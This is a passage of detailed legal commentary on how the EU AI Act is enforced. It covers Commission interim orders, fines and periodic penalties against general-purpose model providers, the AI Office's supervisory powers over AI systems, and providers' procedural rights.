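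Uuk also called it arbitrary to allow interim orders only before proceedings open, since investigations of complex models can take a long time. The Commission kept this limit. Once it opens proceedings, Article 5(3) no longer allows it to make an interim order, even if it then learns of an emergency. The Digital Services Act has the opposite rule, allowing interim measures during proceedings. In April 2024, the Commission opened proceedings over a TikTok programme that rewarded users for watching videos, and announced that it intended to suspend the programme. TikTok suspended it voluntarily two days later, and in August the Commission made binding TikTok's commitment to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently.

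Interim orders under the Digital Services Act and competition law must also run for a specified period, which the Commission can renew. Article 5(3) has no rule on duration, although an order without an end date would be hard to describe as interim.

### Whether the Commission could give itself this power

Articles 88 to 94 of the AI Act, which contain the powers over model providers, do not mention interim measures. The Commission introduced interim measures in an implementing act, which is secondary legislation for putting an existing law into effect. In *Parliament v Commission* (2014), the Court of Justice held that an implementing act may specify the content of a law but may not amend or supplement it.

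CCIA Europe argued that the Commission should delete Article 5(3) because it breaks this rule. It said the AI Act and the EU's general market surveillance law provide for such measures only against AI systems. It added that orders against models could affect many downstream products, might be technically unworkable for open-source models, and gave providers no right to be heard. If the Commission kept the power, CCIA Europe wanted its use to require evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk. The July text contains no such requirement.

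The text of the Act supports the association's main point. As its legal basis, the Commission cites Article 92(6), which concerns evaluations, and Article 101(6), which allows it to lay down "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may end in a fine. An order to take a model off the market is not a safeguard for the provider. Nor is it obviously an arrangement for those proceedings, especially as the Commission can make it only before they begin. The Commission does not explain the power in the recitals of the Implementing Regulation. In the Digital Services Act and Regulation 1/2003, the legislature itself created the power to order interim measures.

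In April 2025, a commentary on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional law, similarly argued that the Commission would exceed its implementing powers if it approved the third draft of the code of practice unchanged.

Uuk's argument for acting quickly shows why the power is useful, but does not give the Commission a legal basis to create it. A better legal argument comes from *Camera Care* (1980). The competition regulation of the time did not mention interim measures, but the Court of Justice held that the Commission could order them where they were indispensable, because otherwise its final decisions might come too late to be effective. The same reasoning could apply to the AI Act. If the power to enforce the rules on models implies a power to act urgently, the Implementing Regulation only sets conditions on a power that the Commission already had.

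Interim orders are difficult to justify under Article 101 of the AI Act because they anticipate a final order. In *Camera Care*, the Commission could eventually have ordered the company to end its infringement. In *Ford* (1984), the Court annulled an interim decision because it went beyond what the Commission could have required in its final decision. Proceedings under Article 101 can end only in a fine, so an order to stop supplying a model does not anticipate their outcome.

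The Commission could reply that Article 93 allows it to request the withdrawal of a model, and that an interim order imposes early what it could later request, but that argument holds only if requests are binding. If they are voluntary, the Commission would be imposing in an emergency a measure it could never impose after a full investigation. If they are binding, it needs interim orders less, because it can request a restriction without opening proceedings and, on a literal reading of Article 93(1)(c), without an evaluation.

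CCIA Europe therefore has the stronger argument on the text, though a court might accept an implied power in a real emergency. Article 101 does not list disobeying an interim order as a ground for a fine, so the Commission would probably have to fine the company for the underlying infringement. An urgent request under Article 93 would be safer, since the Act provides for it and expressly allows a fine for refusal.

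### When the Commission can impose a fine

Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that has intentionally or negligently:

- infringed the relevant provisions of the Act;
- failed to comply with a request for documents or information, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93;
- failed to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

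The requirement of intention or negligence protects a company that did what it reasonably could. If the company installs the requested classifier and a clever user defeats it in a way nobody could have foreseen, the company is not obviously at fault. It has probably been negligent, however, if it misses the deadline because nobody read the Commission's letter. A company would take a risk by arguing in its defence that it believed a request was not binding. In *Schenker* (2013), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that a company could not escape a fine on the ground that its lawyers had wrongly advised it that its conduct was lawful.

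When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and the fine must be effective, proportionate and dissuasive. The Commission must also take account of commitments made under Article 93(3) and in codes of practice, but the Act does not specify how. Keeping a commitment should count in a provider's favour, but breaking one might reasonably lead to a higher fine.

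Article 101 has no formula for calculating a fine, only a ceiling: 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For three companies of different sizes, this gives the following amounts:

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million | 7.5% |
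| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | 3% |

The two limits are equal at an annual turnover of €500 million. Below that, the fixed amount applies, so the maximum fine is larger relative to turnover for smaller companies. A start-up with an annual turnover of €10 million could in theory be fined one and a half times that amount. Under Article 99, which covers operators, the lower of the two limits applies to small and medium-sized firms, so the same start-up's maximum fine at the 3% rate would be €300,000. Article 101 has no such rule for model providers, who have to rely on the Commission, and if necessary the courts, to keep the fine proportionate.

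The maximum fine for a provider in a large group depends on whether the whole group's turnover counts or only the provider's. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11 understanding fines under the AI Act*, Article 101 refers to the worldwide turnover of the whole group. If a subsidiary with a turnover of €200 million provides the model and its group has a turnover of €20 billion, this reading raises the maximum from €15 million to €600 million. It would also prevent a group from lowering the maximum by putting the model into a small subsidiary. But Article 101 refers to the turnover of "providers", whereas Article 99 uses "undertaking", which in competition law covers a whole economic unit. A subsidiary could use this difference to argue for the lower maximum.

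The choice of year also matters for companies that grow quickly. Article 101 does not specify what the "preceding" year comes before. In competition law, the relevant year is normally the one before the fining decision. If the same rule applied here, a company whose turnover rose from €5 billion to €20 billion during an investigation would see its maximum fine rise from €150 million to €600 million.

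The 3% ceiling is lower than the 6% in the Digital Services Act and the 10% in competition law, but it applies to all four grounds. Those two laws cap fines for misleading information at 1% of turnover. A false answer to an information request can therefore cost a model provider three times as large a share of its turnover as it could cost a platform, even if the model turns out to be safe. This makes some sense, because the Commission depends heavily on what companies tell it about their models.

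### Whether the Commission can impose periodic penalties

A periodic penalty payment accumulates, usually by the day, until a company complies. Article 101 refers to "the fine or periodic penalty payment" in the sentence on setting the amount. Articles 10 and 11 of the Implementing Regulation, which limit how long the Commission has to impose and collect penalties, also mention such payments.

Uuk took these references to mean that periodic penalties are available, but pointed out that neither text sets the grounds, procedure or maximum for them. The Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act expressly set all three. He asked the Commission to fill the gap in the Implementing Regulation, but it did not.

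The Commission probably cannot impose periodic penalty payments on model providers. The sentence in Article 101 that confers the power to penalise mentions only fines, as do the article's heading and its paragraph on court review. In *Könecke* (1984), a case about farm subsidies, the Court of Justice held that even a non-criminal penalty needs a clear and unambiguous legal basis. Article 101's passing reference to periodic penalty payments in a list of factors hardly meets that standard, and a rule on time limits in an implementing act cannot supply the missing power. The legislature also knew how to create such payments, because it did so in the Digital Omnibus for operators under the AI Office's supervision.

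At the maximum rate in the Digital Services Act, a company with a turnover of €20 billion would pay about €2.7 million for each day of refusal, or €274 million after 100 days. Under Article 101, the Commission can consider the length of the refusal when setting the fine, but the fine for this company cannot exceed €600 million. If the model earns the company €5 billion a year, paying the fine could cost less than withdrawing the model.

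The Commission could try to impose a second fine if the refusal continued after the first. The company would object that it was being punished twice for the same thing, and the Commission would answer that the later refusal was new conduct. A new request with a new deadline would strengthen the Commission's position, but the Commission would still have to complete new proceedings before the company owed a second fine.

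## How enforcement against operators of AI systems differs

A company that refuses to change its model risks a fine, but the Commission probably cannot impose a daily penalty for continued refusal. If the same company breaks the rules that apply to its chatbot, the AI Office can order a correction, impose a daily penalty and inspect the company's offices in the EU. The powers differ because the chatbot is an AI system. National authorities usually enforce the rules on AI systems, but the AI Office enforces them for certain systems.

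### How a national authority corrects an AI system

Market surveillance authorities get most of their powers from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), the EU's general law on product checks. Article 74 of the AI Act extends that law to AI systems by treating each system as a product. Every member state must give its authorities at least the power to:

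- demand documents and technical data, including access to embedded software;
- enter business premises and carry out inspections without notice;
- buy samples under a false identity and take them apart to look for breaches;
- require a firm to end a breach or remove a risk, and ban, withdraw or recall the product if it does not.

Each member state decides whether its authority can use these powers directly or must go to court first.

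The AI Act also gives market surveillance authorities access to the data sets that a provider used to train, validate and test a high-risk system. They can see the source code only if they need it to assess conformity and have exhausted tests based on the data and documents, or found them insufficient. Article 92, which covers the Commission's access to general-purpose AI models, sets no extra conditions for access to source code.

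Article 79 sets out the usual procedure, which Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act reproduces with the 2026 amendments:

1. The authority has sufficient reason to consider that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and evaluates whether the system complies with the Act.
2. If it finds a breach, it requires the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. The operator must correct every copy it has supplied in the EU.
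3. If the operator does not do enough in time, the authority itself restricts, withdraws or recalls the system on its national market, and notifies the Commission and the other member states.
4. The Commission and the other authorities have three months to object. If nobody does, the measure counts as justified, and the other authorities must take similar steps.

If there is an objection, Article 81 gives the Commission six months from the notification to decide. A system could therefore be banned in Austria and on sale in Slovakia for half a year. The periods are shorter for practices that the Act prohibits, with 30 days for objections and 60 days for the Commission's decision.

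Under Article 82, an authority can require changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. The Commission can likewise request mitigation from a model provider that has broken no rule.

Corrective steps can be milder than withdrawal. The general product law also provides for warnings to users and conditions that a firm must meet before selling the product. At the other extreme, an authority can require the firm to make the product inoperable. Member states set the fines, up to the ceilings in Article 99 of the AI Act, which are 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million for prohibited practices and 3% or €15 million for most other breaches. The higher amount applies, except for smaller firms, which face the lower one.

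### Systems that the AI Office supervises itself

In one short paragraph, the original AI Act gave the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over systems whose provider had also developed the underlying model. The amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), makes the AI Office the only authority responsible for two kinds of system and adds four articles, 75a to 75d, that describe what it can do.

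The first kind, which includes the chatbot in the example, is a system built on a general-purpose model by the model's provider or another company in the same group. Because the whole group is included, the company cannot get a different supervisor by moving the chatbot into a subsidiary. The second kind is a system that is, or is part of, a very large online platform or search engine designated under the Digital Services Act.

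Four exceptions apply to systems from a single company or group. National authorities remain responsible for:

- systems related to products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices;
- high-risk systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water networks;
- systems provided by law enforcement authorities, border authorities or, in direct connection with their financial services, financial institutions;
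- high-risk systems for the administration of justice.

The exception for police and banks depends on who provides the system. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026), a summary by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, refers to systems "used for law enforcement", but the Act's exception is narrower. If a company built a system for analysing evidence on its own model and sold it to the police, the AI Office would supervise the company, because the police did not provide the system. A national authority would supervise the police as deployer.

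The rule on platforms and search engines has no exceptions of its own. On a literal reading, ChatGPT, as a designated search engine, could therefore stay under the AI Office even for a function that one of the exceptions would otherwise cover.

Most deployers also stay under national supervision. The AI Office supervises a deployer only if the deployer is the provider or belongs to the provider's group. If an employer uses the chatbot to rank job applicants, the AI Office supervises the chatbot's provider, and a national authority supervises the employer.

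Recital 32, in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, justifies central supervision of platforms by the need to apply the AI Act and the Digital Services Act coherently. But it also limits cooperation between the Commission's teams, because officials may use information gathered under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. This makes it harder to follow Böswald's advice to connect risk assessments under the two laws.

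The AI Office needs more staff to do more supervision. The Omnibus added a sentence to Article 64 requiring "adequate resources" for the Office, which the original Act did not guarantee. The requirement is still subject to the EU's budget procedure, so it does not secure any particular number of posts.

### Simple requests, decisions and inspections

Article 75a(3) lets the AI Office use either a simple request or a decision to obtain information, or access to data sets and source code, from an operator under its supervision. In both cases, it must state the legal basis and purpose, describe what it wants and set a deadline.

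An operator does not have to answer a simple request, and the request must state this. If the operator does answer, the information must be correct and not misleading. A decision obliges the operator to answer and must mention the operator's right to go to the Court of Justice.

Suppose the company has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, and the AI Office asks it how many complaints it has received about the chatbot. If it ignores a simple request, it owes nothing. If it replies with a false number, the fine can reach 1% of turnover, or €200 million. If it ignores a decision, the fine can reach 3%, or €600 million, and the AI Office can add a daily penalty until the company answers.

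A simple request suits routine questions because the AI Office does not have to adopt a decision that the company might challenge in court. The company does not have to reply, but it has reason to, because the AI Office can follow up with a decision and cooperation is a factor in setting fines under Article 99. A decision is better for obtaining evidence that might incriminate the company.

The Act is unclear about partial answers to a simple request. Article 75a(3) mentions fines for simple requests only where the information is "incorrect or misleading", but Article 75c(4) allows fines for incomplete information in reply to "a request" of any kind. Since a company doesn't have to answer a simple request at all, it would be strange to fine it for answering only in part. A court would probably allow a fine only if the omission made the answer misleading.

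Unlike operators of AI systems, providers of general-purpose AI models must answer every information request. The Commission can fine them up to 3% of turnover for a false answer, compared with up to 1% for operators.

The AI Office can also inspect an operator's business premises in the EU. Its officials may examine and copy records, question staff, and seal rooms or documents for as long as the inspection requires. If the operator obstructs the officials, the national authority must help them, with the police if necessary.

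Where national law requires a judge's permission for an inspection, the AI Office must apply for it. The judge checks that the planned measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but cannot review whether the inspection is necessary or demand the AI Office's case file. Only the Court of Justice can review the legality of the AI Office's decision.

Inspections are of limited use when a company keeps its engineers and records in California. The AI Office can partly compensate by ordering the company to explain its system and to retain all the data and documents needed to assess compliance. A retention order matters most early in an investigation, before the company's routine deletion of old messages removes the evidence.

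### Orders, daily penalties and commitments

If the AI Office has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, it may open an investigation. It can use its powers before opening one, for instance after a complaint, which anyone may make under Article 85. If it finds a breach, it must adopt a decision saying so and, where relevant, order the operator to comply within a reasonable period. The operator must then report what it has done. The AI Office can also recover the full cost of its work on the breach from the operator.

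Under Article 75c(5), the AI Office can impose periodic penalties to enforce its orders, inspections, information decisions and binding commitments. The daily ceiling is 5% of "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover" in the previous financial year. Read literally, "worldwide annual turnover" would allow a penalty of €1 billion a day for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. If "average daily" also applies to turnover, the ceiling is about €2.7 million a day, in line with the Digital Services Act. The legislature must have meant the lower ceiling, since the penalty also has to be proportionate.

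The rules on commitments are also broader for operators of AI systems than for model providers, in two respects. Any operator under investigation can offer commitments for any kind of breach, and breaking them is an express ground for fines and daily penalties.

The table compares the three sets of rules:

| | National authority, AI systems | AI Office, AI systems | Commission, models |
|---|---|---|---|
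| Addressee | Operators outside the AI Office's competence | Provider of the system, and deployers that are the provider or in its group | Provider of the model |
| Authority | Market surveillance authority | AI Office | Commission, through the AI Office |
| Trigger | Sufficient reason to consider the system a risk | Reasonable grounds to suspect a breach | Need for a measure; for mitigation, also an evaluation that raises serious concern |
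| Instrument | Requirement to correct, withdraw or recall, then the authority's own measures | Decision finding a breach and ordering correction | Request for a measure |
| On-site inspection | Yes | Yes | None in Articles 88 to 94 |
| Duty to retain data | Depends on national law | Yes, if the AI Office imposes it | None in Articles 88 to 94 |
| Periodic penalties | Depends on national law | Up to 5% of average daily turnover | Probably none |
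| Highest fine | 7% of turnover or €35 million | 7% of turnover or €35 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Commitments | Depends on national law | For any breach | Only for systemic risks |

The highest fine for operators of AI systems applies only to prohibited practices. Fines for most of their other breaches are capped at 3%, the same as for model providers.

### Why the Commission has weaker tools for models

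Some of the AI Office's powers over operators come from the general product law. National authorities can already enter premises and require corrections under that law, and according to recital 33 of the Omnibus, the AI Office has the same role when it supervises a system. Lawmakers could have extended these powers to models, but for model providers they borrowed only the law's procedural rights, through Article 94.

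The daily penalties and binding commitments came from the negotiations on the Omnibus, not from the product law, which lists neither among its powers. The Commission had proposed to define the AI Office's powers, including fines, in its own implementing act. In a compromise text of 12 February 2026, the Council of the European Union instead set out requests, inspections, commitments and penalties in the Act itself.

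The Council wanted to give the AI Office new powers but also to limit them. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* compared the new inspection powers to those in competition law. It also noted that opening proceedings on reasonable suspicion, previously a duty, had become optional. The February text still let the Commission "further define" the powers by implementing act. The final law allows such acts to cover only time limits, access to the file and the disclosure of information.

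The AI Office's powers over operators are set out in detail partly because governments did not want the Commission to write them. For models, the Act leaves more of the procedure to the Commission, which is why a dispute could arise over whether the Commission may give itself the power to order interim measures.

Inspections can be useful even though the Commission can test a model remotely, because they can turn up evidence that testing cannot, such as emails showing that managers knew of a flaw before release. A model's lack of physical form is also not a reason to rule out inspections, because the AI Office can inspect the offices of a company that provides a chatbot, which is no more physical than the model behind it.

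Lawmakers may have preferred cooperation with model providers because the technology was new and few officials understood it. The code of practice and the structured dialogue fit this explanation. But a preference for dialogue did not require weaker powers, since Article 75c provides for a structured dialogue with operators in the same paragraph as the power to order corrections.

Timing is a more convincing explanation, but an incomplete one. Negotiators added the rules on models to the 2024 Act late in the process, and the Omnibus reopened the rules on systems but left Articles 88 to 94 unchanged. However, the Digital Services Act was law by 2022, so the negotiators could have copied its inspections and daily penalties into the rules on models. The recitals of the Omnibus do not explain why lawmakers left the difference in place.

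The new articles also support the view that the word "request" alone does not make a measure voluntary for a model provider. Article 75c(3) allows a dialogue with the operator "prior to requesting any measure", and the AI Office orders those measures by decision, so the legislature used "request" for a step that is certainly binding. This weakens the argument a provider could make that the legislature writes "order" when it means an order, as it does in the same paragraph. However, the drafters may simply have copied the phrase "prior to requesting any measure" from Article 93.

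The gap matters less if the AI Office can use its powers over a chatbot to investigate the model. Article 75a(8) limits the use of information to "the purpose of this Regulation", which covers the whole AI Act, including the rules on models. The company would object that an inspection must have a stated subject. In *Dow Benelux* (1989), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission could not use documents from an inspection as evidence for a different purpose, but could open a new inquiry based on what it had seen. On that reasoning, if officials inspecting the company over its chatbot found a concealed test report on the model, they could not use it directly to fine the company as a model provider, but they could request it again under Article 91.

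### How national authorities can ask the Commission to act

A national authority that receives complaints about the chatbot cannot itself investigate the company. Under Article 75(2a), it can ask the AI Office, through the member state's single point of contact, to investigate. The authority must name the company, describe the facts and give "well-founded and sufficient reasons" for suspecting a breach. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request and reply within four months, either announcing that it will use its powers or explaining why it will not.

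Article 75a(2) also lets a national authority send a request if it merely has "reason to suspect" a breach, but the provision sets no deadline for a reply. An authority with good evidence should therefore use Article 75(2a) instead.

Article 75(3) sets out how an authority investigating a high-risk system can get information about the underlying model. If the financial supervisor needs the company's test results to judge the bank's scoring system, and cannot get them despite all appropriate efforts, it can send the AI Office a reasoned request. The AI Office must supply the information it considers relevant within 30 days, which may be less than the supervisor wanted.

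If the supervisor wants the company to change something, it must ask the Commission, under Article 88(2), to use its powers over model providers. The request must be necessary and proportionate to help the supervisor with its own tasks. The Act sets no deadline for the Commission and does not expressly require it to explain a refusal. The supervisor is therefore in a weaker position than an authority complaining about the chatbot, even though the same fault may be affecting the bank's customers.

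### A fault in use and a fault in the model

The bank's own lending records may lead its scoring system to treat applicants from one district unfairly. The financial supervisor deals with this fault. It can examine the records, evaluate the system and give the bank up to 15 working days to correct the fault. If the bank does nothing, the supervisor can take the system out of use. Neither the company nor the AI Office is involved.

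The supervisor cannot enforce the high-risk requirements until they start to apply on 2 December 2027. Article 111 exempts a system already in service before that date until its design changes significantly. If the bank introduces its system in 2026 and does not significantly change the design, the supervisor may have to rely on other laws against discrimination for years.

The outcome would be different if the bank bought a finished scoring system that the company had built on its own model. The company would be the provider and, since it is not a financial institution, would answer to the AI Office. The bank would be the deployer and would still answer to the financial supervisor for how it used the system. Establishing whether the system or the bank's use of it caused an unfair result might then require two investigations.

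A fault in the model can involve all three sets of rules. Suppose the model also produces images, and users can easily make it turn photographs of real people into realistic nudes. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited the supply of AI systems that foreseeably generate such images without consent and lack adequate safeguards. The AI Office could order the company to correct its chatbot and fine it up to 7% of turnover, or €1.4 billion on a turnover of €20 billion. If an unrelated firm sold a photo app built on the same model, a national authority would deal with that firm.

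The prohibition applies to systems, so the company could comply by adding a filter to the chatbot without changing the model. The photo app's provider would have to build its own filter. The Commission could ask the company to correct the model for everyone only if the conditions of Article 93 were met. The company might still prefer to retrain the model if that cost less than maintaining filters.

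A general chatbot that writes attack code is not high-risk for that reason alone, and writing attack code is not on the AI Act's list of prohibited practices, so the AI Office may find no breach to correct. It could argue that the general product law lets it require a firm to remove a risk even without a breach, but Article 16 of that law refers to the health or safety of a product's users, and attack code mainly harms other people. The Commission would probably have to treat the danger as a fault in the model, and could not then use the inspections and daily penalties available against the chatbot.

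## The provider's procedural rights

Before the Commission can fine a model provider, it must set out its case in writing and give the provider at least three weeks to answer. The AI Act requires only a shorter and simpler hearing before the Commission requests the withdrawal of a model, even though withdrawal may cost the provider more than a fine.

### During the investigation

Article 78 of the Act, on confidentiality, allows the AI Office to request only data that is strictly necessary to exercise its powers, and requires authorities to protect the data they receive with adequate cybersecurity (CCIA Europe, 2026). The European Commission's *Recital 167* lists intellectual property, trade secrets and national security among the interests that authorities should protect.

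The association complained that the draft Implementing Regulation disregarded the cybersecurity duty in Article 78(2). In the European Commission's favour, the July text applies that provision to outside experts as well. The EU treaties also require these experts to keep professional secrets, even after their work has ended.

Neither the Act nor the Implementing Regulation mentions a right to silence. In *Orkem* (1989), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that a company must answer factual questions and hand over documents, even incriminating ones, but that the Commission may not force it to admit an infringement. The same rule would probably apply to model providers, since they also face fines. The Commission could then demand the records of a provider's safety tests, but not a statement that the provider had negligently skipped some of them.

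Legal advice may be less protected than an American provider expects. In competition cases, the Court of Justice protects a company's correspondence with its lawyers only if the correspondence concerns the company's defence and the lawyers are independent and qualified in Europe. In *Akzo Nobel* (2010), the Court confirmed that advice from in-house lawyers does not qualify. If it applied these rules to providers of AI models, a Californian company might have to produce memos from its own legal department and from its American law firm.

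### Before the Commission requests a measure

Article 94 of the AI Act applies Article 18 of the general product law, Regulation 2019/1020, to model providers, with the necessary changes. More specific rights in the AI Act still apply (text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94 Procedural Rights of Economic Operators of the General-Purpose AI Model*).

The European Parliament and Council wrote Article 18 for national authorities. With the Commission in their place, it requires the Commission to:

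- state the exact grounds for any measure, decision or order;
- send it to the provider without delay, with information on the available remedies and their time limits;
- hear the provider beforehand, within an appropriate period of at least 10 working days.

The Commission may act before hearing the provider if the matter is too urgent to wait, on grounds of health, safety or another public interest that the law protects. It must hear the provider as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure. For example, if criminals were using a model to attack hospitals, the Commission could ask the provider to switch off a function immediately and hear its objections the following week.

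Article 18's reference to remedies under national law has to be adapted, because a company that wants to challenge the Commission must go to the EU courts. The Commission would therefore have to explain how to do that and by when. This helps companies because EU institutions have no general duty to tell them how to contest decisions.

The provider's right to a hearing probably does not depend on whether a request under Article 93 is binding. Recital 164 mentions the rights in Article 18 directly after requests for corrective measures, and Article 94 would have little purpose if it did not cover the most serious step that the Commission can take before a fine. The Commission might still argue that a request is not a "measure, decision or order" and so needs no hearing.

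On a literal reading, Article 18 also covers a decision requesting access to a model, so the Commission would have to hear the provider before testing begins. BSA, a software industry association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, wanted the Implementing Regulation to require a structured dialogue before every such decision (BSA, 2026). The Commission did not add this requirement, but Article 94 may already give providers much of what BSA wanted. The drawback is that a provider with two weeks' warning could prepare its model for the test.

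The period to respond must be "appropriate" and last at least ten working days. In *Sopropé* (2008), a customs case, the Court of Justice accepted that 8 to 15 days was in principle enough for an importer to comment, but left the national court to check the circumstances, including the complexity of the case. Ten working days should be enough to explain a missing training summary but, unless the danger is urgent, may be too few to answer a technical report and show how a withdrawal would affect 4,000 dependent firms.

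Article 94 also addresses part of CCIA Europe's objection to interim orders, the lack of a hearing. The association had asked the Commission to add the rights in Article 18(3). The July text still does not mention a hearing, but an interim order is a decision, so Article 94 should apply to it directly.

### Before the Commission imposes a fine

Article 101 requires the Commission to send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's views before imposing a fine. Under the Commission's Implementing Regulation, the provider replies in writing within a period of at least 21 days, set by the Commission. The period starts on the first working day after the findings arrive, and weekends count from then on. If the findings arrive on Friday 8 January 2027, the 21 days run from Monday 11 January to Sunday 31 January, so the earliest possible deadline is Monday 1 February.

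The Commission does not have to consider anything it receives after the deadline. As with information requests, it can extend the deadline, but it must consider whether the delay would harm the proceedings.

The March draft set a minimum of 14 days, as PPC Land reported, the same as in the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. CCIA Europe asked for at least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases. The minimum in competition law is four weeks, so the final figure of 21 days is halfway between that and the minimum in the two digital acts.

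The reply may not exceed 50 pages of 4,700 characters each, or roughly 39,000 words. Annexes do not count towards the limit if they serve only as evidence and are proportionate in number and length. CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to be able to waive the limit in response to a reasoned request, but the July text does not allow this. Few companies will need more space for legal argument, though technical reports that mix evidence with argument are a problem. If a company's expert writes 80 pages on why the Commission's test was flawed, the company cannot be sure that the report will be exempt from the limit.

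A company's reply must be in an official EU language, and supporting documents in any other language need a translation. An American company can submit its internal records in English, while a Chinese company may have to translate thousands of pages before the deadline. The Commission treats files containing malware as not received until the sender has corrected the problem. In a case about attack code, the evidence may itself be malware, so the company should agree with the Commission beforehand on how to deliver it.

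BSA criticised the lack of an oral hearing and an independent hearing officer, both of which companies have in competition cases. It argued that written submissions alone may not be enough for disputes about a model's architecture, training or systemic risks. The July text added neither an oral hearing nor a hearing officer. Companies also have to defend themselves in writing under the Digital Services Act.

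EU law does not generally require an oral hearing, so the lack of one is unlikely to make a fine unlawful. The lack of a hearing officer may matter more in practice. In competition cases, a hearing officer who is not part of the investigating team can settle disputes over deadlines and access to documents. Under the AI Act, the Commission settles these disputes without an independent official.

The Digital Services Act and EU competition law expressly forbid the Commission to base a decision on objections that the company could not comment on. The AI Act has no such provision for model providers, but the same rule follows from the right to be heard. For example, if the Commission has accused a provider only of giving false information, it cannot fine the provider for poor cybersecurity without first sending new preliminary findings.

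### Access to the file

A provider can ask to see the Commission's file only after it has received the preliminary findings. The Commission then gives it every document mentioned in the findings, with business secrets and other confidential information redacted.

The Implementing Regulation gives wider access to the file to a small group of lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the provider names in advance. These advisers may not be employees of the provider. They may normally read all documents on the file without redactions, but may not share the contents with the provider. An adviser who joins the provider or a competitor during the investigation, or within three years after it, must tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer have access to the documents.

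In the Hungarian case, the company would receive the language specialist's report, because the findings would rely on it. Its outside experts could read the 2,000 test letters and the model's answers, and check whether the specialist had counted the errors correctly. If the bank's confidentiality claims covered the letters, the experts could not show them to the company's engineers, who might recognise at once that a formatting fault had caused half of the errors.

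The advisers have one week to ask for a version that the company may see, or for permission to add advisers. The Commission grants such requests only in exceptional cases where the access is indispensable for the defence.

In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold a document even from the advisers, if disclosure would harm the firm that supplied it more than it would help the defence. It can also give them redacted copies instead of unredacted ones to avoid a disproportionate delay or administrative burden. Internal documents of the Commission, the AI Board, the scientific panel and national authorities are excluded from access altogether. For example, if an AI Office official had written a memo doubting the specialist's method, the company would probably never learn of it.

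CCIA Europe raised the opposite objection, calling access to the file "overly broad". It feared that source code and trade secrets could reach third parties, and wanted access limited to people who need to know. A company may have reason to hold both positions, because it may be accused in one case and a source of evidence in the next. Under the same rule, its experts could read a competitor's test results in the first case, and the competitor's experts could read its results in the second.

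### Protecting business secrets

A company that supplies documents may have to mark the business secrets in them, justify each claim and provide a redacted copy. If it misses the Commission's deadline, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.

The Commission can reject a confidentiality claim if the information is not secret or if an overriding interest justifies disclosing it. It must first tell the company that it intends to disclose the information and give it one week to object. If the company objects, the Commission must adopt a reasoned decision and then wait at least another week before disclosing anything.

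The second week gives the company time to go to court. In *AKZO Chemie* (1986), the Commission had given a company's documents to a competitor that had complained about the company. The Court of Justice held that the Commission should first have adopted a decision and given the company a chance to challenge it, because disclosing a secret to a competitor is irreversible.

CCIA Europe asked for more than a week to object when many documents are in dispute, but the July text keeps the one-week period. The general power to extend deadlines does not apply, because it covers deadlines that the Commission sets, and the regulation sets this one. A provider that submits thousands of files should therefore prepare its reasons for secrecy at the same time.

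By voluntarily supplying its emails and test letters, the bank that complained about the model agreed that the provider may have access to them under the rules on access to the file. The bank can still mark its business secrets, but a complainant that doesn't want to be identified has reason to consider which documents it attaches.

### How long the Commission can wait

The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. If the conduct continues, the five years begin when it ends. A company that operates without a copyright policy for eight years can therefore still face a fine up to five years after it adopts one.

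Any step the Commission takes for its investigation or proceedings restarts the five-year limitation period, but the total may not exceed ten years. Time during which the Commission's decision is before the EU courts does not count. For example, if a company gives a false answer on 1 March 2027 and the Commission opens proceedings on 1 March 2031, the period runs until 1 March 2036. A further information request in 2035 would restart the period, but it would end on 1 March 2037 because of the ten-year limit. A two-year court case would move that limit to March 2039.

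CCIA Europe wanted a closed list of steps that interrupt the period, a pause instead of a restart, and a ten-year limit without extensions. The Commission accepted none of these. Uuk had defended the five-year periods as consistent with the EU's other digital and competition laws, and the interruptions as necessary for complex investigations. His argument is persuasive for the restart after a formal step but weaker for the phrase "any action", because a company may not know the Commission has acted and may delete records it will need for its defence.

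After a fine becomes final, the Commission has another five years to collect it. These periods do not apply to requests for measures, so the Commission can ask a provider to correct a model however long ago it was released. This is reasonable, since a request concerns a problem that still exists.

### The gap between a request and a fine

Because the Commission can request measures before it opens proceedings, a provider may have to answer a proposed withdrawal without the fuller rights that apply to a fine:

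| | Before a requested measure | Before a fine |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's case | Exact grounds, stated in the measure | Preliminary findings, sent beforehand |
| Time to reply | At least 10 working days; afterwards if urgent | At least 21 days |
| Access to the file | No express right | On request, after the findings |
| Limitation period | None | Five years, normally ten at most |

Because of this gap, a company that waits can also lose its chance to challenge a request. Suppose the Commission requests the withdrawal of a model, the company refuses, and the Commission opens proceedings six months later. The company then sees the file and discovers that the evaluators tested an outdated version. If the request was binding, the deadline for challenging it has already passed, and EU courts do not usually let a company dispute a decision it could have contested in time. The company could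 ask the Commission to reconsider because of the new facts, or argue that it had not acted negligently, but it would have lost its best argument, which is that the request itself was flawed.

If the request was not binding, the company could not have challenged it separately, so it can still raise the point when it challenges the fine. Since nobody yet knows which view the courts will take, a cautious company would sue as soon as it receives the request.

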